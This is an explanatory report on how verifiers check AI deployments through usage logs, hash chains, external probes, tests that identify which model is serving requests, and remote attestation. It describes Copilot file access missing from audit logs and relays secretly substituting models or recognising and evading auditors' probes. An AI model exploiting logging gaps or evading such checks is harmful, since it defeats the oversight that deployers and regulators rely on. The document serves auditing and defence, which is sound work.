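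The May review missed what journalists reported three months later. Smith partly explained this by saying that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. But the billing records that supported the report in September had been Microsoft's own all along. The May review had looked for evidence of harm to people, which billing records are unlikely to contain, and Microsoft learned from the August article which customer, service and country to check.

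A verifier can ask for usage records, such as a monthly record of how much of each AI service the deployer used and in which region, without asking the vendor to read the deployer's files. Most customers would object to a vendor reading their files to check how they used its products, and a hospital or a newspaper would have good reason to. If a deployer claims that it doesn't use speech transcription, but the vendor has billed it for 10,000 hours of transcription, the verifier can tell that the claim is false without opening any recordings.

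## Reading usage logs and judging whether they are complete

A vendor's bill can show that somebody used speech transcription, but it rarely identifies the person or the setting that allowed it. A good usage log identifies both. A log with no entries for a capability is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody used the capability, but somebody may also have deleted the entries, or the software may never have written them.

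### What a log has to record

Suppose the transport authority's nightly comparison shows that face matching is on for the depot staff. A complete log would contain the change that caused this and any searches that followed:

| Field | Change of setting | Use of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48190 | 48213 |
| Time (UTC) | 9 March 2026, 13:52:04 | 9 March 2026, 14:07:31 |
| Event | Setting changed | Capability invoked |
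| Capability | Face matching | Face matching |
| Software version | 7.4.1 | 7.4.1 |
| Account | admin-03 | depot-017 |
| Details | Depot staff: from "inherits from account" to "on" | One photograph submitted, two possible matches |
| Request number | None | R-5530192 |

The log should record the version in use because an update can change what a function does without changing its name. It should also record the old and new values whenever a setting changes, so that a verifier can work backwards from today's settings to those of any past date. A request number lets the verifier match a search with a line on the vendor's bill. Refused attempts belong in the log too, since a blocked search is evidence that the capability was off at that moment.

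Gaps in the log also have to be detectable. Numbering entries consecutively makes it possible to spot a missing entry in the middle. An automatic "still running" entry every few minutes makes it possible to tell a quiet night from one when logging had stopped. Claude Cowork, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic that carries out tasks with a user's files, can send numbered events to the customer's monitoring system, but the numbering restarts when a session resumes after a pause. A program that treats every break in the sequence as a deletion will therefore raise false alarms.

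Real logs contain some of these fields. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, an entry in its audit log for large organisations has a time, an event type and, where available, the account, device and network address. When a user changes the name on an account, the entry includes the old and new names, and a log should do the same for changes to settings. But the entry for a new conversation shows only that somebody started one, so a verifier can't tell from it whether the model searched the web. An export covers the past 180 days.

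### How a chain of hashes exposes later edits

The examiner in Normandy could not rule out that somebody had removed entries from BriefCam's log. A hash chain makes such removals detectable. When the system writes an entry, it adds the hash of the previous entry and hashes the two together. If *E*ₙ is the text of entry *n* and *h* is the hash function, then *H*ₙ = *h*(*E*ₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁), so every hash depends on all the entries before it. At set times the system sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, who keeps it.

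In this example, four invented characters stand in for each full hash:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:52 admin-03 turns face matching on | none | 5c1e |
| 2 | 14:07 depot-017 runs a face search | 5c1e | a840 |
| 3 | 14:16 admin-03 turns face matching off | a840 | 27fd |

The auditor receives the hash 27fd. That evening the administrator changes entry 2 to "runs a vehicle search" to hide the original search. The hash of entry 2 is now 91b6, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, a840, so the chain is broken. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 would then contain a hash that matches no remaining entry.

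A more careful administrator would also recalculate entry 3, and the log would then look consistent to anybody who checked only the log. But its last hash would be something like d302, while the auditor's copy is 27fd. The auditor's copy would also reveal the removal of entry 3, which would leave a valid chain of two entries ending in a840. A hash chain is therefore weak evidence that a log is intact if the deployer or vendor controls the whole log and no outsider has a copy of the last hash.

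A hash mismatch shows that somebody altered the log but not what it used to contain. If the auditor has a hash for every hour, the first mismatch narrows the alteration down to an hour. An administrator can rewrite anything logged since the last hash was delivered without being detected, so frequent deliveries leave less time for such changes. As with the nightly export, a missing delivery should set off an alarm.

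These checks cannot detect events that the system never recorded. If the software records changes of settings but not searches, the log consists of entries 1 and 3, with entry 3 containing 5c1e. Every hash is correct, so the auditor would receive a matching hash for a log that omits the search. An entry that was false when it was written would also pass. Remote attestation can provide evidence of which program wrote the log, but a verifier still needs to know which events that program leaves out.

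### Comparing the log with an independent count

A verifier needs a count from another source to detect events missing from a usage log. Suppose the vendor billed the transport authority for 10,000 calls in one month, but the authority's log for that month contains only 9,700. Even if none of the logged calls is a face search, there could still have been anywhere from zero to 300 face searches that month.

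Many such differences have harmless causes. The bill and the log may use different time zones, or the vendor may charge twice for a call that failed and ran again. A test system may use the same account without writing to the same log. The verifier can sort the 300 missing calls by day and account to tell these causes apart. Ten missing calls every day suggest a program that the log doesn't cover, while 300 missing calls on one afternoon suggest that logging stopped.

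Equal totals can also mislead, because 300 missing entries and 300 duplicates cancel out. Matching the request numbers one by one avoids this, but it doesn't help if the vendor calculates the bill from the same log, since both would then omit the same calls. Some bills, such as a flat monthly fee, contain no usable count. Anthropic describes the cost figures in Cowork's event stream as approximations, so small differences between those and the invoice mean little.

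If there is no second count of calls, a verifier can make one by running known calls and looking for them in the log. If a share *p* of calls is missing from the log at random, the chance that *n* test calls all appear is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if 300 test calls all appear, the log is probably missing fewer than 1% of calls. But the calculation applies only to calls like the ones in the test, so thousands of ordinary test calls can miss an omission that depends on the wording of a request.

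### File access that Copilot did not log

Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was trying to generate log entries to test a product in July 2025. The log normally recorded the file when he asked Copilot to summarise it, but not if he also asked Copilot not to link to the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this worked with any file and that he first noticed it by accident.

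Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier security staff use to track known flaws, because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to notify customers. Michael Bargury, co-founder of another security company, had already shown the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025).

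The fix applies to new requests and can't restore missing records, so a file's absence from the Copilot entries for at least a year before the fix is poor evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it. Microsoft's fix confirms that the flaw was real, but how often it left out records is unknown. Korman thinks that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has an incorrect log, but he tested only his own company's system.

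The two accounts also differ on whether the log contained an entry. Korman writes that the log was empty, while heise online describes an empty log entry. If an entry existed without the file's name, a verifier could still have established that somebody used Copilot, but not what it read. If there was no entry, the verifier could not have learned from the log that Copilot had been used at all.

The audit log deliberately omits the text of prompts and answers, but Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that customers can collect prompts through a separate Microsoft tool for legal searches. An organisation that still has its prompts from early 2025 might be able to check the audit log for gaps by finding requests to summarise a file and looking for matching records.

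### Gaps that Anthropic documented

Claude Cowork had a larger gap at first, which Anthropic disclosed. In March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) stated that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, the programming interface large customers use to retrieve records. The conversations stayed on each user's computer. Anthropic told organisations that need audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

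According to the same page, Cowork was on by default. An administrator who never read the page could have had Cowork enabled for every member, and a search of the audit log would have shown no use of it. Syracuse University's security assessment, *Claude Cowork*, concluded that the university would be unable to see centrally what Cowork was used for or which files it opened.

Customers could already receive Cowork's event stream, though Anthropic warned that it did not replace audit logs. The stream can also fail silently. For sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, the address of the customer's monitoring system must meet several technical conditions. An administrator can save an address that doesn't meet them, and the cloud sessions then send no events to it (Anthropic). A lack of cloud events might therefore mean that nobody has used Cowork in the cloud, or that the address is invalid.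 Running a test session in the cloud would show which explanation is correct.

Anthropic has since closed much of the gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced session records that include prompts, answers, tool calls, times and the user's identity. At its beta launch, the extension left out some ways of running Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, including sessions through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A deployer could therefore have complete records of sessions run one way but find no records in the Compliance API of sessions run another way.

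Coverage still depends on the customer's plan. The Compliance API is for Enterprise customers and customers who build applications on Anthropic's platform, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. For the second group, it contains administrative events but no prompts or answers, so a verifier would need the deployer's own records to see those. Smaller organisations on the Team plan have Cowork but not the Compliance API. Organisations that have switched on the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, can retrieve only the last 30 days of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. A verifier who visits such an organisation once a quarter will see about a third of the activity unless somebody has saved the rest.

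A documented omission harms an inquiry much less than an undocumented one like Copilot's, because the verifier knows from the start what the log leaves out. But the documentation changes, so it is worth keeping a dated copy of the version that applied during the period being examined.

### Police reports without a first draft

Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs an acknowledgement and copies the text into the final report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

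In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One using user manuals, police emails, settings and other public records. It found that a police department could export two kinds of log, one covering a single report and the other a single user. Both record that an officer requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, and the user log also records changes to Draft One's settings. EFF found no function for listing all the officers who had used Draft One or all the reports written with it.

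In response to EFF's requests, the police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not produce a list of Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required each report to include a sentence disclosing the use of AI and could search for the product's name. This search would miss any report from which an officer had left out the sentence.

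At a public discussion, Axon's product manager said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", and explained that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon employee first told them to go through each user's log. Axon then wrote that it tracked the reports internally. It exported the list for the police and later supplied code so that they could export it themselves. Axon had not answered EFF's request for further clarification when EFF published.

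EFF, which wants police to stop using AI for reports, concludes that there is no meaningful way to audit Draft One and that Axon designed it that way. Axon's own explanation supports this for the drafts, but the missing list looks more like neglect, since Axon told Frederick that "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". A department can still find out, though slowly, whether an officer has used Draft One. It can't recover which words came from the software, and a defendant may care more about that than about whether the officer used it.

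The first AI draft is the only record of what the software contributed to a report, and keeping it adds just one document per report. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every version of a report. Storing every edit would be excessive, but the comparison is imperfect because the officer wrote all of those versions.

California adopted this compromise in Senate Bill 524, which became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *SB 524*, each police agency must have a policy requiring any report written wholly or partly with AI to identify every AI program used. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, according to the California State Senate. The law firm LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* describes the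 duty as covering all drafts, but the Senate's description and EFF's both refer to the first. LCW adds that an audit trail must identify who used AI, who made changes and which footage the software used, and that agencies had to adopt their policies by 1 January 2026.

Draft One, as EFF described it, could not comply with California's requirement to keep the first draft of an AI-written report, because it kept no drafts. A verifier in California can test whether an agency's version complies by choosing a recent report and asking for its first draft. The law may still leave some use unrecorded. If an officer generates a draft, reads it and then types a report from scratch, the requirement may not apply because the report may not count as AI-written, though the officer's log should still show the request for a draft.

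### What European law and the draft standard require

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems than SB 524, but its logging rules for most of them are less specific. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in July. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying certain risks or a substantial modification, and to monitoring by the vendor after sale and by the deployer during operation. Articles 19 and 26 require vendors and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the logs a vendor controls.

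These articles don't generally require a record of each capability. A vendor of recruitment software could log every score the software gives an applicant but not record when an employer switched on video interview analysis. Whether that omission is lawful would depend on whether the change is relevant to one of Article 12's purposes, and the vendor is the first to judge this. Ordinary office assistants are mostly outside the high-risk category, so the articles would not have applied to most uses of Copilot or Cowork.

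The exception is remote biometric identification, which includes searching recorded footage for a face. The log must contain at least the start and end times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If a search finds no match, the log must still show when it took place but need not include the photograph used. These entries are close to a usage record for this one capability, but they don't have to include who started the search, the software version or changes to settings.

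Article 26 also requires police to document each search of this kind in the relevant case file, and deployers to report annually to the authorities on their use. A regulator could compare the case files with the automatic log, and any logged search without a corresponding case file would need an explanation. The annual reports can combine several deployments and omit sensitive operational data, so their totals may not match the other records exactly.

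None of these logging duties applies yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Stand-alone systems have until December 2027, and systems that are part of products covered by other EU safety laws have until August 2028 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

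Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case (Osborne Clarke). A police force could use an existing face search product for more than three years from now without these logging duties, and a private company might never face them if its product's design does not change significantly. Where the duties do not apply, the contract is the main way to get such records.

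Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that by June ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft and a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft in September. The international standard describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information, and is designed for use with a risk management system. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft also includes risk management activities to identify which events to log, with special provisions for remote biometric identification.

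Both drafts therefore seem to base the choice of which events to log largely on a risk assessment. This is sensible for a standard that must cover everything from spam filters to medical devices, but a vendor that considers a capability harmless may not log its use.

### How long to keep which entries

If a log goes back *R* days and somebody reads it every *T* days, each reading covers *R* / *T* of the time since the last one, or all of it when *R* is at least *T*. A deployer that keeps logs for six months and has one audit a year leaves about half the year unexamined. Logs can also expire before anyone notices a problem. The Ventura County sheriff's office discovered its month of out-of-state queries almost 11 months after they ended, when a six-month log would no longer have contained them. BriefCam's default retention of 365 days would barely have been enough.

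The cost of storage is seldom a good reason for short retention. At 500 bytes an entry, the transport authority's 10,000 calls a month would take up 60 megabytes a year. A service with a million calls a day would need about 180 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap to store. Full transcripts might be 100 times as large. Staff time spent reviewing logs usually costs more than the disks.

Privacy is the stronger objection, and it applies to more than search logs. An assistant's transcripts may contain medical details or an employee's complaint about a manager. Leaving out the content reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. Cowork's event stream includes users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect, even when the customer has excluded content (Anthropic), and a folder may be named after a patient.

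Most claims about whether a capability was on or used can be checked without seeing the content it processed, such as photographs and transcripts. The deployer can therefore delete that content after a few months, unless an investigation has started, and keep the usage entries without it for as long as it keeps records of settings changes. Each entry can identify the user by a code, with somebody outside the department holding the list that matches codes to names. Claims about purpose require more information. For example, a promise to search number plates only for burglary cases is hard to check without knowing what each search was for, so the entries for those searches need a case number, which reveals less than the plate.

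Deleting personal data from a hash chain would normally break the chain. To avoid this, the system can store a photograph separately and put only a hash of the photograph and a secret random number in the log entry. Without the number, nobody can test a guess by hashing a photograph they already have. After six months the deployer deletes the photograph and the number, and the chain still verifies.

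## Testing the running system from outside

The verifier gets inventories, settings and logs through the deployer or the vendor. A verifier who can use the product like any other customer can also gather evidence directly by sending it a probe, which is a test input that should trigger one capability.

Passing a test is much stronger evidence that a capability is on than failing it is that the capability is off. Suppose the transport authority also runs a chatbot for passengers and says the chatbot can't read the web. The verifier publishes a page at an address nobody else knows, puts eight random letters on it, and asks the chatbot what is on the page. If the chatbot returns the letters, it can read the web, because the chance of guessing them is about one in 200 billion. If it doesn't, web access may be off, but the page may also have failed to load, or the authority may have given web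 access only to staff accounts.

A response to a probe shows that the capability is present, enabled and reachable from the account that sent the probe. It doesn't show that anybody else has used the capability. Asking the chatbot whether it can read the web is a poor test, because a language model's answer about its own tools can be wrong, whether that answer is yes or no.

### Designing a probe

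A good probe has a result that only the capability being tested could produce. Such a probe is harder to design for face matching than for web access, because video-analysis software may also find people by their clothes. The verifier could photograph a volunteer in a red coat, then film the same volunteer in a blue coat while somebody else walks past in the red one. If a search with the photograph finds the volunteer, the system is probably matching faces. If it finds only the other person, it is probably matching clothes.

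A successful probe uses the capability, so the people in the video have to consent, and where the law forbids the search, the verifier also needs legal permission. The verifier should also record the time of each probe, so that nobody reading the usage log mistakes the probe for a search by the deployer's staff.

Side effects can reveal a capability that the chatbot's answers don't show. The server hosting the verifier's web page records every visit, so its records may show that something fetched the page even though the chatbot never repeated the word. This is weaker evidence, because a security program that scans links could also have fetched the page.

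Before taking a lack of response to a probe as evidence that a capability is off, the verifier should try the same probe on a system where the capability is known to be on, such as a trial account from the vendor. This shows how often the probe gets a response when the capability is on. Repeating the test with the capability off shows how often something else produces the same response.

Auditors should probe the system from ordinary accounts at varied times. A vendor may release a feature to some customers before others, and a deployer may enable one only for the night shift. A deployer that can identify the auditor's account can also switch a feature off for that account only.

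Unusual wording can also reveal a tester. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a test for identifying language models. They want probes to resemble ordinary requests and be easy to replace, because a company that recognises a probe can treat it differently. They rewrote their questions in four formats, including conversational questions sent one at a time. The test gave the right verdict in every trial of all four, so ordinary-looking probes needn't be less accurate.

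### How many silent probes are enough

If a capability acts on a share *r* of requests and the verifier can always tell when it has acted, the chance that *n* independent probes all miss it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the same formula as for test calls and an incomplete log. The table shows how many probes bring that chance below 5%.

| Share of requests on which the capability acts | Probes needed for 95% detection |
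|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A program can send 299 probes to a chatbot in minutes, but 299 face searches with volunteers would be a large project.

The verifier may not recognise every response that the capability has affected. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prove a version of the formula for requests that a company secretly sends to another model. They multiply the share of affected requests by the chance that an affected reply can be recognised. If a capability acts on 1% of requests and the verifier recognises half of those cases, the effective share is 0.5%, and a 95% chance of detecting the capability takes 598 probes.

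The independence of the probes matters even more. If the capability is on for 1% of accounts, rather than for 1% of each account's requests, then 299 probes from one randomly chosen account have only a 1% chance of finding it. The verifier would need to try about 299 randomly chosen accounts to have a 95% chance.

A verifier can usually combine probe results with other evidence, such as how common the capability is among similar deployers. If 200 of 1,000 similar deployers have the capability on, the starting probability is 20%. If each probe has a 30% chance of a response when the capability is on and no chance when it is off, five probes will produce no response from all 800 deployers with it off and from about 34 of the 200 with it on, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.168. A deployer with no responses after five probes therefore has a probability of 34/834, or about 4%, of having the capability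 on.

Now suppose that half of the deployers with the capability on would recognise the tester and hide it. Those 100 stay silent whatever the verifier sends, and about 17 of the other 100 stay silent by chance. The probability that a silent deployer has the capability on is 117/917, or about 13%. More probes of the same kind hardly help, because even after a million, 100 of the 900 silent deployers would still be hiding the capability, which is 11%. To get below that, the verifier has to make the probes harder to recognise or find another kind of evidence.

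A response can also mislead if something other than the capability occasionally produces it. With a false response rate of 1% per probe, sending one probe to each of the 1,000 deployers would produce about 60 true responses and 8 false ones. After a single response, the probability that the capability is on would be 88%. A second response to a fresh probe would raise this above 99%, provided errors on the two probes are unrelated.

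These figures depend on the starting probability, which a verifier can rarely measure. Starting from 50%, five probes that detect nothing would leave a 14% probability that the capability is switched on, assuming the deployer is not hiding it. Repeating the calculation with several starting values would show whether the decision changes.

### Which model is answering

The best-developed outside tests identify which language model is behind an interface. This matters because a deployer may have approved one model after safety tests that don't apply to another, and a different model may have capabilities the deployer promised to avoid.

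*Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats the model name in a hosted interface as a claim, because the company running the interface could be using an older version, a cheaper substitute or a compressed copy. The incentive to do this is strongest for relays, which resell access to other companies' models. A relay can charge for an expensive model and send the requests to a cheap one, in which case the deployer may be the one deceived.

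Several teams published tests for this in 2026. In each, the auditor compares the suspect interface with a trusted copy of the claimed model, called the reference. The tests differ in which behaviour they compare.

Fang and colleagues test an interface with questions about moderately obscure facts. Most models know common facts, and a model answers extremely obscure questions inconsistently. Some questions in between get the same answer from one model repeatedly, right or wrong, while other models often answer differently. GPT-5.4, for example, consistently gives 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The auditor stores the reference's answers to such questions, then asks it again to measure how often its answers change, and calculates a cautious upper limit on that rate. If the suspect interface disagrees with the stored answers more often than would be plausible at that limit,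 the auditor flags it.

Language models are also bad at making random choices. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose among options such as letters, numbers or colours. They ask each of five such questions 50 times and compare how often each option comes up. Zhang and colleagues ask for random numbers or strings and train a classifier to recognise the patterns in each model's answers.

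*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model chooses tools. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as calendar tools with different names, and gives it a neutral request like scheduling a meeting. Different models tend to choose different tools.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works with ordinary prompts. The auditor sends the prompts, runs the claimed model on a separate computer, and calculates how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for how much randomness the interface seems to use, the auditor counts the replies that remain too improbable.

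| Test | Reference the auditor needs | Size of one audit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF, Fang and colleagues | A trusted interface to the claimed model | 105 to 681 questions, depending on the model | Caught 155 of 155 substitutions by models of the same or a lower price tier; no false alarms in 16 trials |
| DFA, Miao and colleagues | 5,000 stored replies from a trusted interface | 250 requests | Right verdict in over 99.5% of audits for four claimed models |
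| AgentProv, Wang and colleagues | A trusted interface, or the auditor's own copy of the model | 1,000 requests | Separated all 630 pairs of models; no false alarms in 36 trials |
| IRIS, Zhang and colleagues | A trusted interface, and replies from possible substitutes | 80 requests | With 30% of requests substituted, caught 85% on average, with 1.7% false alarms |
| API-TAIL, Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's weights, the numbers that define it | 200 requests | With 10% substituted, caught at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms at any of 26 honest interfaces |

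Cost is not a major obstacle. Four of the five papers include an estimate of the interface charges for an audit, and each estimate is below a dollar.

The results deserve some caution, because each team tested its own method. A true false alarm rate as high as 17% is compatible with seeing none in 16 trials. Fang and colleagues later ran 28 more trials, also without a false alarm, which lowers that limit to about 7%. They also ran Zhang and colleagues' test on their own 16 honest interfaces, and it flagged four. Fang and colleagues had a reason to find fault with a rival method, but four out of 16 is hard to reconcile with a false alarm rate of 1.7%, so the rate probably depends heavily on the conditions.

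The main results from Fang and colleagues also concern cheaper substitutes, which a relay uses to save money. A regulator may worry more about a deployer that claims to use a weak model but runs a stronger one. The test caught only 72 of 85 such substitutions, because a stronger model can reproduce many of the weaker one's correct answers. All 13 misses involved weak reference models with relatively few usable questions, so a larger set of questions might help.

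The need for a reference limits who can be tested. If the model's weights are secret, the only reference is usually the vendor's official interface. An auditor can use that to check a relay, but not to check whether the official interface runs the model the vendor names. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model independently and test even its developer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) partly relaxes the need for a reference by comparing very short replies across many models. This comparison can also suggest which model family an unknown model belongs to.

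### Honest differences that look like substitution

A provider can serve exactly the model it advertises and still fail a test, because the replies also depend on the system prompt and the temperature. A system prompt is a set of instructions, often added by the provider, that the model receives before the user's message. The temperature, which the provider also chooses, controls how random the replies are.

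Wang and colleagues measured the effect by adding system prompts to five models that they ran themselves, so any alarm was false. Their own test, which compares tool choices, raised one false alarm in 15 trials. MET, an earlier test that compares the text of replies, raised ten, three of them when the system prompt was a single space. Another text-based test, RUT, raised eight. Comparing tool choices produced fewer false alarms because a small change in the instructions alters a model's wording more easily than its choice of tool.

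This casts some doubt on earlier surveys. MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, a result often cited as evidence that substitution is common, but some of those 11 may have been serving the right model with an added prompt.

The test from Miao and colleagues is also sensitive to such changes. They instructed a DeepSeek model to answer directly, to write in lower case or to use a particular data format, and the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits under each instruction. A Claude model passed at least 69% of audits under every minor change. An auditor therefore can't assume that a false alarm rate measured on one model applies to another.

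Mei and colleagues allow for honest variation by setting the alarm threshold high enough to cover a list of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the claimed model, but this protects only the configurations on the list. When they took five settings that discourage repetition off the list, the false alarm rate at the model developer's own interface rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

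An outdated reference can also cause false alarms. Fang and colleagues retested 11 interfaces after about six months. Ten still matched their original answers, but the mismatch rate for GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An honest relay for GLM-5 could therefore have failed an audit based on the old answers. The auditor should retest the reference at about the same time as the suspect.

In an audit of real relays, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 interfaces on six platforms, and 12 of 42 when they included five more platforms. Chance alone should produce about two false alarms in 42 tests, so most of the 12 probably differed from the reference in some real way. Prices suggest substitution. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged five of the cheaper versions but only one of the more expensive ones. However, the cheaper versions may have used different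 prompts or settings, and Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause requires independent evidence. An auditor who flags a relay should ask for its routing records before accusing it of fraud.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A relay can save money with less risk by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. This should be easy to detect according to the simple formula. If a relay substitutes 10% of requests, the chance that 200 probes all miss the substitute is less than one in a billion.

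A substituted reply often looks normal. In the hardest of Mei and colleagues' short-reply settings, about 10% of the 200 replies came from the previous release of the claimed model, and the test raised an alarm in only 33% of audits. With long replies from the same older release on its developer's own platform, it raised an alarm in at most 7% of audits, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. The two releases are so similar that few replies revealed the substitution. Substitutes from other model families were much easier to catch.

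Zhang and colleagues report their 85% detection rate for 218 of 272 pairs of models. They excluded the other 54, many of them closely related models, as too hard to tell apart. They also compared providers that offer the same publicly available model and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in compression and software. A test sensitive enough to catch partial substitution may therefore flag two providers as different even when both honestly serve the same model.

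The tool-choice test detects substitution only when it affects a larger share of requests. Wang and colleagues could no longer detect it when half of the requests went to the real GPT-4o and half to a smaller version.

Most of these results come from mixtures that researchers made by choosing at random which replies to substitute. A real relay could choose by content. If it sent only long documents to the cheaper model, an auditor asking short questions would never receive a substituted reply. Some probes should therefore resemble the requests on which a relay would save the most money.

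Some fingerprints can also be imitated, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a pass is weaker evidence when the provider is determined to cheat than when it is careless.

A vendor's cooperation can strengthen the evidence without giving the auditor access to the running system. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor registers each model in advance and trains a small addition that makes the model favour a secret set of words when it writes the short summary of its reasoning that accompanies an answer. The auditor later counts those words. But passing this test is evidence only about the summary. If the vendor produces the answer separately, another model could have written the answer. Tying the answer to a particular model would require an additional check, such as remote attestation.

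### Tools and safeguards

A tester who has identified the model still doesn't know which tools it can use or which safeguards apply. The same model can be limited to answering questions in one product and able to search the web or send email in another, depending on what the deployer has connected to it.

Fang and colleagues questioned models through three programming assistants, each of which adds its own long instructions, and got the same verdict as through the plain interface. The test is therefore good for identifying the model, but a pass doesn't show which tools those assistants had enabled. The tool-choice test doesn't show this either, because it measures which of the auditor's own calendar tools the model chooses and doesn't include the deployer's tools.

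Miao and colleagues state that a failure on their test doesn't show whether the mismatch comes from a different model, an added tool, a search of outside documents or some other change.

Safeguards have the same problem. A deployer may rely on a system prompt that forbids medical advice, or on a separate filter that blocks certain replies. A test designed to ignore differences in system prompts will pass the right model even if the safeguard is missing, so the verifier has to send requests that the safeguard should block. If the system answers one, the safeguard failed at least once, but a refusal may come from the model's own training rather than the deployer's filter.

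Sensitivity to settings can, however, help a verifier detect changes. The verifier could record how the deployer's own application answers a set of questions on the day its configuration is approved, then ask the same questions every week. A mismatch wouldn't show what had changed, but it would be a reason to inspect the settings again. The method would miss some changes and react to some harmless ones, including updates to the model, so it can supplement periodic checks of settings but not replace them.

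Researchers have also begun to design tests for individual settings. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a reference-free way to audit reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

The token counts used for billing can reveal hidden instructions. Tokens are words or parts of words, and many interfaces report how many each request contained. Wang and colleagues compared the reported count with the count they expected for their messages. In a scan of 75 interfaces, 44% departed from the model's official format, and some of these added hidden system prompts. Tool descriptions can take up tokens too, so an unexplained rise after an update could mean that somebody has connected a new tool or only lengthened the instructions. Passengers using the authority's chatbot wouldn't normally see the count, so the verifier would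 have to get it from the authority or the vendor.

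## Remote attestation of code and configuration

An outside test can show that a system has changed, but the verifier then has to ask the deployer or the vendor what the change was. With remote attestation, some of that information comes from the hardware. The processor signs a report on the software and settings it has loaded, and a verifier can check the signature from anywhere.

The software has to run in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Phones use these areas to protect fingerprints and secret keys. Cloud companies rent out machines with larger ones as "confidential computing".

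### From the chip to the verifier

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical specifications for the internet, describes the roles in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with what it should contain, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. If the transport authority's video analysis runs in a trusted execution environment in the vendor's cloud, the attester is the vendor's server. The verifier could be an auditor, and the relying party could be the city council, which decides whether to renew the contract.

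The check has five steps:

1. The chip maker builds a private key into the processor and vouches for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before running it. The hashes combine into a single value, the measurement.
3. The auditor sends the server a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the challenge.
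5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and the challenge against the number sent. The auditor then compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement that the approved software and settings would produce.

Without the challenge, the vendor could save a good report from March and send it again in June.

If *C*ₙ is the *n*th component that the server loads and *h* is the hash function, the measurement after that component is *M*ₙ = *h*(*M*ₙ₋₁, *h*(*C*ₙ)). Software can extend the measurement in this way but can't return it to an earlier value without a restart. A malicious program that loads late therefore can't remove the evidence that it loaded.

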